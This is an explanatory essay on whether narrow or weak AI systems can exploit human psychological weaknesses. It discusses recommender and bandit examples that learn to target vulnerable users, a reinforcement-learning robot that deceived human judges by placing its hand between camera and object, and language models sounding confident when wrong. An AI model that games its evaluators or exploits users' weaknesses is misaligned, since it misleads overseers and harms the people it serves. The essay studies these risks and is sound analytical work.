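# Can narrow AI systems model human psychology and exploit human weaknesses?

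## What do "narrow", "model of a person" and "exploit" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence people when they rank posts in a news feed, pick advertisements, play games against human opponents or hold conversations. Some AI safety researchers study whether such systems can come to take advantage of their users, even when no designer wants that. Most of the worry concerns very capable systems. Some people think a system with limited abilities cannot understand humans well enough to manipulate them. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what they mean by "limited" and "manipulate".

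Limited systems can differ widely. Suppose a person repeatedly picks heads or tails, and a program predicts each pick using only the earlier ones. The program can do nothing except guess. Now suppose a lonely person writes to a chatbot every evening. The chatbot can reply on any subject, though often clumsily, and the person may act on its replies.

### Narrow systems and weak systems

A narrow system performs well in only one domain or kind of task, even if it excels there. A weak system may handle many tasks, but much less well than the best systems of its time. The coin-guessing program is narrow, while a chatbot that runs on a small language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) is weak.

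This distinction borrows from "Levels of AGI", a scheme proposed by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind (2023, in *Position*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scheme has two axes, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how a system compares with humans at a given task. It starts at "emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better), rises through competent, expert and exceptional (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and ends at superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance.

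A narrow system can have a higher performance rating than a general one. Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Stockfish as narrow and superhuman. They class Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as general but only "emerging" in performance. They counted it among the frontier models at the time, but it is weak by the standards of 2026, so whether a system counts as "weak" depends on the date.

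Recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond, count as narrow. Morris and colleagues give them as an example of people using AI as a consultant, a role they think a competent or expert narrow system can fill. Their example risks for this role include radicalization and "targeted manipulation", so their scheme does not limit manipulation to general systems.

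In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees, and they propose six levels, which measure breadth more finely than two columns do. They place the Go-playing program AlphaGo at the level for a single speciality, Waymo's self-driving car one level higher, and ChatGPT-3.5 one level above that because it works across unrelated domains. They also rate "efficacy", which is how much a system can affect its surroundings. AlphaGo rates low because it can change only the outcome of a game, while ChatGPT-3.5 rates higher because its answers can influence what people think and decide. A system's opportunity to harm people therefore depends on both its skill and what its operators connect it to.

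### Training, objectives and size

Most of the systems relevant here learn their behaviour from data. A developer sets up a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and chooses an objective, which is the score that training should raise, such as clicks, wins or approval. The program repeatedly produces outputs, and the training procedure scores them and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score. The procedure doesn't check why an output scored well, so if alarming headlines draw more clicks than sober ones, training for clicks favours alarming headlines.

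*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. With too little data, training or capacity, the system may never learn the behaviour, which is one reason to expect that some weak systems will do less harm than their objectives would allow.

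Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender as an example. At step 1 the user is in some state s₁, which includes mood, tastes and beliefs. The system shows a post a₁ and receives a reward r₁, such as a click. If the objective is r₁ alone, the best action is to show whatever this user will click right now. If the objective is the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, the system also has an incentive to show posts that change the user's later states s₂ and s₃ so that later clicks are easier to get.

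Chatbot developers use a variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the chatbot's replies, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high predicted rating. The objective is human approval, and people can approve of inaccurate replies. As a possible example, Carroll and colleagues mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because an authoritative tone led raters to approve wrong answers.

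The size of a neural network is its number of parameters, which are mostly weights and constants. The network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them and a constant together, and passes on the result. A layer of five units with ten inputs has 50 weights and five constants, for a total of 55 parameters. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about seven billion. A larger network can capture more complicated patterns, but the data and the length of training matter too, and a small network can beat a large one on a narrow task.

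### Three ways a system can come to affect people

The crudest way is search without a model, in which the system tries outputs and keeps those that score well, without representing why people respond as they do. For example, a program might show each visitor one of fifty headlines at random, count the clicks, and from then on use the headline that got the most.

A behaviour predictor forecasts what a person will do from what that person or others did before, without explicitly representing beliefs or motives. Examples include the coin-guessing program and a recommender that estimates how likely someone who finished three cooking videos is to finish a fourth. A predictor can also estimate how people will respond to a headline that nobody has tried, which bare search can't do because it has no clicks to tally.

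A mental-state model is an internal representation of what a person believes, wants or feels, which the system uses to predict what the person will do. For example, a chatbot with such a model might represent that its user believes her friends have forgotten her and wants reassurance, and base its reply on that.

A "human model" is any representation of human behaviour, judgement or minds inside a system, including behaviour predictors and mental-state models. (AI researchers also use "model" to mean the whole trained program, as in "language model".) It can be hard to tell from outside which kind a system has, because sufficiently accurate predictions of behaviour may look like insight into motives.

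A system's place among the Levels of AGI also does not show whether it models mental states, because Morris and colleagues deliberately rate what systems accomplish and not how they do it. An expert-level recommender could work entirely by predicting behaviour, and a weak chatbot could contain a crude model of mental states. Being narrow and lacking such a model are therefore separate limits, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

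### Weaknesses, and what it is to exploit one

A weakness is a regular feature of human perception, choice or emotion that someone else can use to influence a person against their own interests. It has to be regular because a learning system can't learn to exploit a mistake that happens only once. A weakness need not be a defect. The wish for company can be exploited, for example, but it serves most people well most of the time.

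Some weaknesses are limits of perception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give two examples: images that flash by too fast to notice, and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The first is probably less effective than its reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes popular accounts of subliminal advertising as almost certainly "wildly exaggerated".

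Biases in decision-making are better documented. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) traces them to heuristics, the shortcuts people use to make decisions, and cites the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Wording also affects choices. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Carroll and colleagues point to the sunk-cost fallacy, which a recommender could exploit to keep people watching a long video series because they have already spent hours watching it.

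A third kind of weakness is emotional need, such as the need for company, approval or reassurance. The European Commission describes a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make its users dependent on it. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found human-like appeals particularly effective on people seeking social connection.

The last kind of weakness lies in a particular person's circumstances. Debt, though not a psychological trait, can make a ruinous loan look acceptable, and an algorithm that targets ads for such loans at poor postcodes exploits this. Personal quirks also belong here. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) describes systems that learn which prompts work on an individual and rearrange a website to match, as if a cafeteria could move its dishes for each customer.

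Exploiting a person means doing better at one's own objective by using that person's weakness in a way that harms them, whether or not anyone intends it. If the coin game is played for money, the guessing program is about the simplest example. Its score rises because people fail to pick at random, and that habit makes them lose bets. The harm can be as small as a few pennies, since the definition sets no minimum. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster also changes what is in people's heads, but it doesn't exploit them because they benefit.

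Harm is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The comparison is easy for a lost bet. For a recommender, it is unclear whether "without it" means a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform. People's tastes and opinions also change by themselves, so comparing people before and after they use a recommender is weak evidence of harm.

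Other writers use "exploit" differently. El-Sayed and colleagues define exploitation as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances, whether or not the victim ends up worse off. The European Commission defines it as "objectively making use of" vulnerabilities in a harmful way, which is closer to the sense above. However, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers a narrower set, those due to age, disability and social or economic situation, including debt. It leaves out loneliness because anyone may experience it, though the separate ban on manipulation may still apply when a system exploits loneliness.

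### Manipulation, persuasion and the dispute over intent

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their reasoning, whereas persuasion works by giving them reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues make the same distinction but use "persuasion" to cover both kinds of influence. In their terms, rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session.

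Carroll and colleagues instead use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In their account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't, while manipulation probably requires some degree of concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call them manipulation. Concealment is therefore better treated as a frequent sign of manipulation than as part of its meaning.

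Manipulation and exploitation overlap but are not the same. The coin-guessing program exploits the player without manipulating them, because it never influences their picks. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate to steer a patient towards a beneficial operation may be manipulating the patient, but is not exploiting a weakness to the patient's disadvantage.

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation also requires intent. Many definitions written with human manipulators in mind include it. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to reach some aim and be reckless about the means. Carroll and colleagues see problems for software whether or not intent is required. If it is not, then a system that tries random actions early in training and once hits on a covert, harmful one could count as having manipulated someone by accident. But requiring intent means that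 someone has to detect it in a program. They suggest that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed test for this. Some formal definitions compare an action with its alternatives using the system's own model of the world, which in many systems cannot be inspected.

Laws also differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The European Commission reads the EU's ban on manipulative AI as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, even if no human intended it. The Commission exempts incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

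The definition of exploitation above doesn't require intent, because requiring it would decide the question about narrow systems in advance. On most accounts, a search without a model of the person cannot intend anything towards her, even if it empties her bank account. In the other definitions, intent separates exploitation from accidental harm, and here the system's objective partly does so. Training tends to remove a harmful output that appears once by chance and doesn't raise the score, but an output that does raise it tends to recur, including with other users.

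## Why would a narrow system be thought harmless to people?

One reason to expect narrow systems to be harmless is that they know too little about humans to take advantage of them. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To exploit people, a system must model their psychology.
2. Modelling human psychology takes general capability.
3. Narrow systems lack general capability.
4. So narrow systems cannot exploit people.
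5. A system that cannot exploit people cannot do grave harm through them.
6. So narrow systems are harmless in this respect: they cannot do grave harm through people.

"Through people" means by using or changing what people believe, feel or do. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian harms someone directly, so the argument doesn't cover it.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusions must be too. Suppose a narrow system exploited people. It would have to model their psychology (premise 1), so it would have general capability (premise 2), which narrow systems lack (premise 3). Therefore no narrow system can exploit people, and by premise 5 none can do grave harm through them.

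Premise 3 is true almost by definition, because a narrow system performs well in only one domain. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) predicts that even everyday tools will start to model their users' minds. If a shopping assistant did that but still performed well only in shopping, it would remain narrow, and premise 2 would be false. The argument therefore depends on premises 1, 2 and 5. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though narrow systems might still be harmless for some other reason.

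"Model their psychology" is ambiguous, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If predicting behaviour is enough, premise 2 is false, because the coin-guessing program predicts behaviour and can do nothing else. If the system must model mental states, premise 2 is more plausible, but the program is a counterexample to premise 1, because it wins people's money without modelling their mental states. A defender could reply that such small losses don't matter and restrict premise 1 to serious exploitation. The argument would then also have to assume that small losses, spread over millions of people, never add up to a grave harm.

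As it stands, the argument doesn't cover weak systems. A small chatbot is general, so premise 3 doesn't apply to it, and a defender has to argue instead that it models people too poorly to exploit them. Poor overall performance is only modest evidence of this, because a chatbot that fails at arithmetic might still be good at flattery. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, says it expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".

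### Why the premises look plausible

Premise 1 fits the common picture of a con artist, who notices a victim hesitating, guesses what the victim fears and changes the story. Some researchers think software needs the same ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls theory of mind, the ability to recognise what others believe, want, intend and feel, "essential" for such attacks, because the system must predict how its targets will respond to different tactics. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also holds that manipulation and deception require theory of mind.

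Neither paper's claim establishes premise 1. A system can exploit people without manipulating them, as the coin-guessing program does. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* also concedes that arguing from a missing ability means assuming one has listed every mechanism a system might use.

*AI Awareness* (2025) makes the weaker claim that an AI that understands human psychology can exploit it. Its example is a scam email with personal details, which the target is more likely to trust than a dull template email. Understanding helps, but criminals still send template emails because those find victims too. People also manage much of their social life without working out what others are thinking. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) calls it a misconception that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind, since people tend to rely on shortcuts in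 everyday dealings.

The best support for premise 2 is that understanding human psychology draws on knowledge of everything else. To predict whether a woman will lend her brother money, it helps to know about her debts, his drinking, what happened to the last loan and what their mother would say. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine, which looks more self-contained. It argues that medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", so an AI can't keep getting better at medicine forever without starting to reason about that world. This should be even truer of psychology, because people can think about anything.

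But MIRI's point is about unlimited improvement, and exploiting someone may take only a little knowledge. A system with no information about the woman's family may still learn that she opens messages late at night. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, writes on the Keep The Future Human website that for nearly any discrete, well-defined human task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do the task better than people do. Guessing which of two headlines a particular person will click is one such task.

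Other tasks that seemed to require broad understanding turned out not to. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that programs mastered chess without "understanding" and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. A narrow system can also perform well despite gaps in its grasp of its subject. KataGo was one of the best Go players in the world in 2022 when researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder as no amateur would, according to *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A system might likewise be good at getting clicks even if its model of the people clicking has large gaps.

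A narrow job can also require broad knowledge. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed building AI as a collection of separate services, and gave language translation as an example of one that could be safe and perhaps superintelligent. To translate a love letter well, a program needs some grasp of what the writer means and how the reader will take it. Doing only one thing is therefore poor evidence that a system contains no model of people.

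Premise 5 seems plausible because people can ignore or switch off a system that has no hold on them. However, a system can do harm through people without exploiting anyone. A doctor may have good reason to trust a diagnostic program and give the wrong drug when it errs, though the error does not benefit the program. A person may also use a narrow tool against someone else. A voice-cloning program has no model of how grandparents think, but a criminal who understands them can use it to imitate a grandson who needs bail money. Because the criminal does the exploiting, the program could satisfy premise 4 and still contribute to the harm.

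### No understanding, no aims, no reach

Chess engines are the most familiar evidence that narrow systems are harmless, because they play far better than the best humans but have never talked anyone into anything. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have improved a great deal since. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives Stockfish a rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the standard rating formula, Stockfish should score about 98% against him.

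Chess engines' good record has at least three possible explanations. They don't understand people, their objective concerns only the game and not people, and all they can do is choose moves. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that Deep Blue could not steer a car to the shop for milk or even play draughts. Because all three explanations fit chess engines, we can't tell from their record which of them is responsible.

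A recommender system is a better test than a chess engine of whether ignorance of people makes a narrow system harmless. A chess engine would not threaten its opponent's finances even if it understood the opponent perfectly. A recommender system's objective is usually about human behaviour, such as clicks or viewing time, and its outputs reach millions of people. If it understands nothing about them, that ignorance is their only protection.

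A narrow system's lack of aims gives people only limited protection. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answers the objection that machines can't have goals by saying that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it has goals in any human sense. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some outcome much more likely without, for example, searching for new ways to bring it about. Such a system probably wouldn't plot against its users, but if its objective is to sell loans and certain wording sells more loans to desperate people, training can favour that wording.

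People are protected from a program like AlphaGo because its domain is limited to a board game. But some narrow systems, such as those used in advertising or matchmaking, have human behaviour as their domain, so they can affect people a lot without leaving it.

The numbered argument relies only on the system's lack of understanding. A chess engine can only move pieces, which is a good reason to trust it, but that reason doesn't apply to a news feed.

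### "Harmless" and "unable to take over"

Most well-known writers who favour narrow or limited AI claim only that it can't take over, or that it won't cause extinction or catastrophe. A system takes over if it gains control of society and people can't regain that control. A system that can't take over isn't necessarily harmless. For example, a social media feed that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning harms them, but nobody expects it to take over.

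The clearest cases are proposals to build "tool AI" instead of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is dangerous because it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. He writes that such tools pose risks "we can govern" and are not existential threats.

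This case depends little on lack of understanding. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre counts an auction-bidding bot (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo (capable but narrow) among the least problematic systems. He says that being a tool does not make a system "inherently safe", and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He also lists personalised persuasion, attention capture and manipulation as a significant threat from the AI that his plan would permit. He expects addictive feeds to develop into content generated for a single person, and says that society's failure so far to control the attention economy "does not bode well". His remedies include rules on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users first. He thinks that people can "maybe" manage tool AI, or "probably" if they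 have the will and coordination to do it, which is a much weaker claim than step 6, the conclusion that narrow systems are harmless.

Tegmark is similarly cautious in writing. In *The Hopium Wars*, he defines tool AI as AI "that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. Tool AI is therefore controllable by definition, but a narrow system does not automatically qualify as tool AI. He says that tools carry risks and wants binding safety standards that are stricter for more dangerous tools, much as regulators treat fentanyl differently from hammers.

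In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), Tegmark asked the US Senate to require independent audits and licences for narrow AI in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. As a cautionary example, he cited social media recommenders, which he blamed for polarization, fabricated news and significant harm to mental health. Whether or not he is right about all of these effects, he evidently does not think narrow systems are harmless.

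Speeches and newsletters are less carefully worded. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes Tegmark promising "an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI as long as we don't build AGI". The Future of Life Institute said in a newsletter that tool AI offers the benefits of advanced AI "without the catastrophic risks". Someone reading quickly could take either statement as a promise of safety, though even the newsletter's claim covers only catastrophic risks.

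*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing human extinction by AI, aims in its first phase to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The title refers to humanity's route past superintelligence, not to narrow AI. According to a critic, starship006 (2024), in *Note 1*, the plan's safety conditions are that no AI improves other AIs, breaks out of its environment or is "unbounded", and that general intelligence is limited. None of these conditions addresses manipulation. A policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI proposes that regulators oversee models above certain thresholds of computing power and general intelligence. Many recommender systems might fall below both. Leaving them out makes sense in a policy against superintelligence, but it doesn't mean anyone has found them safe.

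Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to arguing that an AI is harmless because it lacks ability. *The Shallowness of Current AIs* says that ChatGPT is not "going to kill you tomorrow" because current AIs are still shallow in some ways, and that it isn't clear how long this will last. MIRI, where both of them work, discusses AIs "weak and narrow enough to be passively safe" in the way that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is "genuinely not smart enough to kill you". Both passages attribute safety to a lack of ability, but the harm they discuss is killing people. MIRI also considers a medical AI trained on facts that exclude anything about human psychology, and still calls the project extremely dangerous and recommends against it.

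Sceptics about superintelligence also tend to accept that AI can do harm without it. The writer Cal Newport makes both points in the title *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human control, but he has warned about narrow algorithms. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, but compares its potential impact to that of electricity and the internet. The essay also predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if that is right, trained humans already talk people out of their savings, and a program that only matched them could target far more people at once.

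## Can a system exploit people without any model of them?

The coin-guessing program shows that a system can exploit people without modelling their mental states, at least when the stakes are small. This counts against the argument that narrow systems are harmless, which assumes that a system must model people's psychology to exploit them. The program still predicts its opponent, but some plants exploit insects' minds without modelling them at all.

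### Orchids, cuckoos and giant eggs

The flowers of *Ophrys*, a genus of Mediterranean orchids, imitate the smell, look and feel of a female insect. As *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* explains, a male lands on the flower and tries to mate with it, and packets of pollen stick to his body. If he then tries another flower of the same species, he may pollinate it. He gets nothing in return, and he usually loses interest after a few minutes.

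Some orchids attract male insects by imitating females, though an orchid has no nervous system and no model of the insect's. Their ancestors varied slightly in scent and shape, and the plants that attracted more males left more offspring. Over many generations, this amounts to a search without a model that favors whatever produces more offspring. The results can be very precise. According to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*, sexual deception typically involves a nearly perfect imitation of the female's sex pheromone, and each orchid attracts almost exclusively males of one insect species or a few close relatives.

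A single common cuckoo chick exploits the reed warblers that raise it by making begging calls that stimulate them as much as a whole brood of warblers would, according to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*. The chick has a brain, but it doesn't need to know why warblers respond to the calls.

A search for whatever works can also find signals that work better than a faithful copy. Biologists call an exaggerated signal that gets a stronger response than the real thing a "supernormal stimulus". *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes the classic experiments, in which herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a fake beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a lifelike one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg". An experimenter could discover that preference by trying odd shapes and watching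 the birds, even though a perfect knowledge of gull eggs would not have suggested a cube.

These tricks can fail outside the setting that produced them. When researchers tested cuckoo begging calls on barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the swallows fed their young less. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks, however, can adjust to a new host. They normally sound like young fairy-wrens, but if researchers move them to a thornbill's nest, their calls gradually change to match those of young thornbills, according to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*. The chicks may do this by varying their calls and repeating those that bring food, which would be a second search within a single lifetime.

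People are harder to fool than bees because they can reason about a trick and warn each other. But they also have predictable responses they don't choose, and software can search for tricks much faster than evolution can.

### Two notifications

Suppose a language-learning app sends each of its 10,000 users one notification a day, chosen from two messages. The first, "Today's lesson is ready", is neutral, and 2% of users open it. The second is "You will lose your streak". Most users open it at the same 2% rate, but 5% of users find it very hard to ignore and open it 30% of the time. Its overall open rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

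The app chooses between the messages with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, records the result, and increasingly picks the most successful option while still occasionally trying the others. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Here the algorithm stores only four numbers, which are how often it has sent each message and how often users have opened each one.

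On the first day, the algorithm sends each message to a random half of the users. On average, about 100 users open the neutral message and 170 open the streak message. The chance that the neutral message gets more opens is about one in 100,000. From then on, the algorithm sends the leading message to 90% of users and picks a message at random for the rest, so about 9,500 people a day get the streak message.

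If everyone got the message, the app would have 340 opens a day instead of 200. All 140 extra opens would come from the 500 susceptible users, whose combined total would go from 10 to 150. If they lose sleep to open the app, or open it to relieve a dread that the message caused, the app is exploiting them. Nothing in the algorithm represents loss, dread or compulsion, or even the fact that some users differ from others.

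The system doesn't need the writer of its messages to have a model of psychology. The person who wrote the streak message may have understood loss, but they may also have meant only to be cheerful about streaks, with no idea that 5% of users would react so strongly. A program could even generate thousands of messages by shuffling phrases, and the system would use the same tally to pick out the ones that work.

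Suppose the algorithm now receives one fact about each user, whether they opened the app after midnight in the past week. This is true of 80% of the susceptible users and 10% of the others. The algorithm keeps one tally for users who opened the app after midnight and another for those who didn't. The expected daily opens are as follows.

| Group | Users | Opens if all get the neutral message | Opens if all get the streak message |
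|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the app after midnight | 1,350 | 27 | 139 |
| Did not | 8,650 | 173 | 201 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 340 |

The streak message still does better in both groups, so the algorithm would send it to everyone. But suppose some people who get the message turn notifications off, so the company deducts half a point from the score for every 100 streak messages sent. With a single tally, the streak message still scores higher, by 2.9 points per 100 users to 2. With two tallies, it scores higher among the late-night users (9.8 to 2) but lower among the rest (1.8 to 2), so the algorithm now sends it mainly to late-night users. About 30% of them are susceptible, compared with 5% of all users.

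The message has become targeted at vulnerable people, although the company only added a column of data and a small charge for annoyance. With two tallies, the algorithm is arguably a behaviour predictor, though about as crude as one can be, and it still has no idea why the late-night users respond. (Feed ranking systems work with far more data and are a subject of their own.)

### Fooling human judges

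In the notification example, a person proposed the message that turned out to be harmful, but training can also produce a trick that nobody proposed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that chatbot developers use. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A program called a reward predictor learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips have scores A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B), which is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A is one point higher than B. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

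The method failed with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The judges watched from a single viewpoint, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, and depth is hard to judge in a flat picture. They approved grasps that hadn't happened, and the robot they trained couldn't grasp.

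This training involved a human model, because the reward predictor forecasts people's choices. But the robot could learn which hand positions got better scores without either it or the predictor representing that people were watching through a camera or what they believed about the object.

Asking for more human judgements doesn't necessarily fix such a problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the start of training, a program learning to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting judgements throughout training corrects errors like this because people can see them. When people can't see an error, they approve it each time and so reinforce it. The same can happen when developers train language models on human approval. OpenAI's researchers solved the grasping problem by adding thick white lines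 to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The program's trick relied on a single weakness in one camera arrangement, and it failed when the arrangement changed.

Researchers have long known that they can make an image-recognition network mistake a bear for a truck by changing the image's pixels very slightly. They calculate which tiny changes to a photograph would raise the network's score for "truck", apply them, and repeat. To people, the result usually looks like the same bear with some noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these changes also affect people.

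In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered images and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were fairly large, up to 32 steps on the 256-step scale of pixel brightness. People's error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it. In three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants could look at two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked. The researchers asked, for example, which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 to 16 steps, people on average picked the version that the networks scored higher about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

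The last of these experiments is the most convincing. One version of each photograph leaned towards one category and the other towards a different one, and people's answers changed with the question, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted picture. But with the smallest changes, people chose as predicted on only 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in making the images chose as predicted on 85.3%.

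The experiments harmed nobody, and the altered images didn't make anyone mistake an omelette for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a weak effect could matter across a whole population, but they didn't test whether such changes can, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy. The networks also had some information about people. They had learned from photographs with human labels, and in the first experiment the researchers added a layer that imitates the blur of the retina. The images probably worked because people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A network built and trained only to label photographs can therefore serve as a rough stand-in for human vision.

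Users of ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, read understanding into replies that it produced without any model of them. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the rest into a template. If someone typed that they were unhappy about their job, it could ask how long they had been unhappy about their job. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

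Some users confided in ELIZA and felt that it understood them. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. ELIZA had no objective and gained nothing from this, so it didn't exploit anyone. However, a company could use a bandit algorithm to choose whichever of ELIZA's templates kept people talking. The company could then profit from users' loneliness even though the system had no model of it.

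### When is a model necessary?

The best-known mathematical argument for the premise is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how much outcomes vary, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

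Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action, so its actions are a function of the state, R = h(S). Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. The outcomes would vary less if it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, so the regulator can't be optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses just one of them.

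Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than their paper's title suggests. They say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator which just copied the state to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that h, the mapping from states to actions, could even be constant, so that the regulator takes the same action in every state. By that standard, an app that sends everyone the same streak message would count as a model of its users.

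Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They show that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as information comes in. But they stress that these beliefs may be trivial. Even a doorstop qualifies, with a single "belief" that never changes. A defender of the premise could use this result to argue that the bandit's tally is a model of its users. But if even a doorstop has a model, then having one requires no general capability, and the argument's second premise would fail instead.

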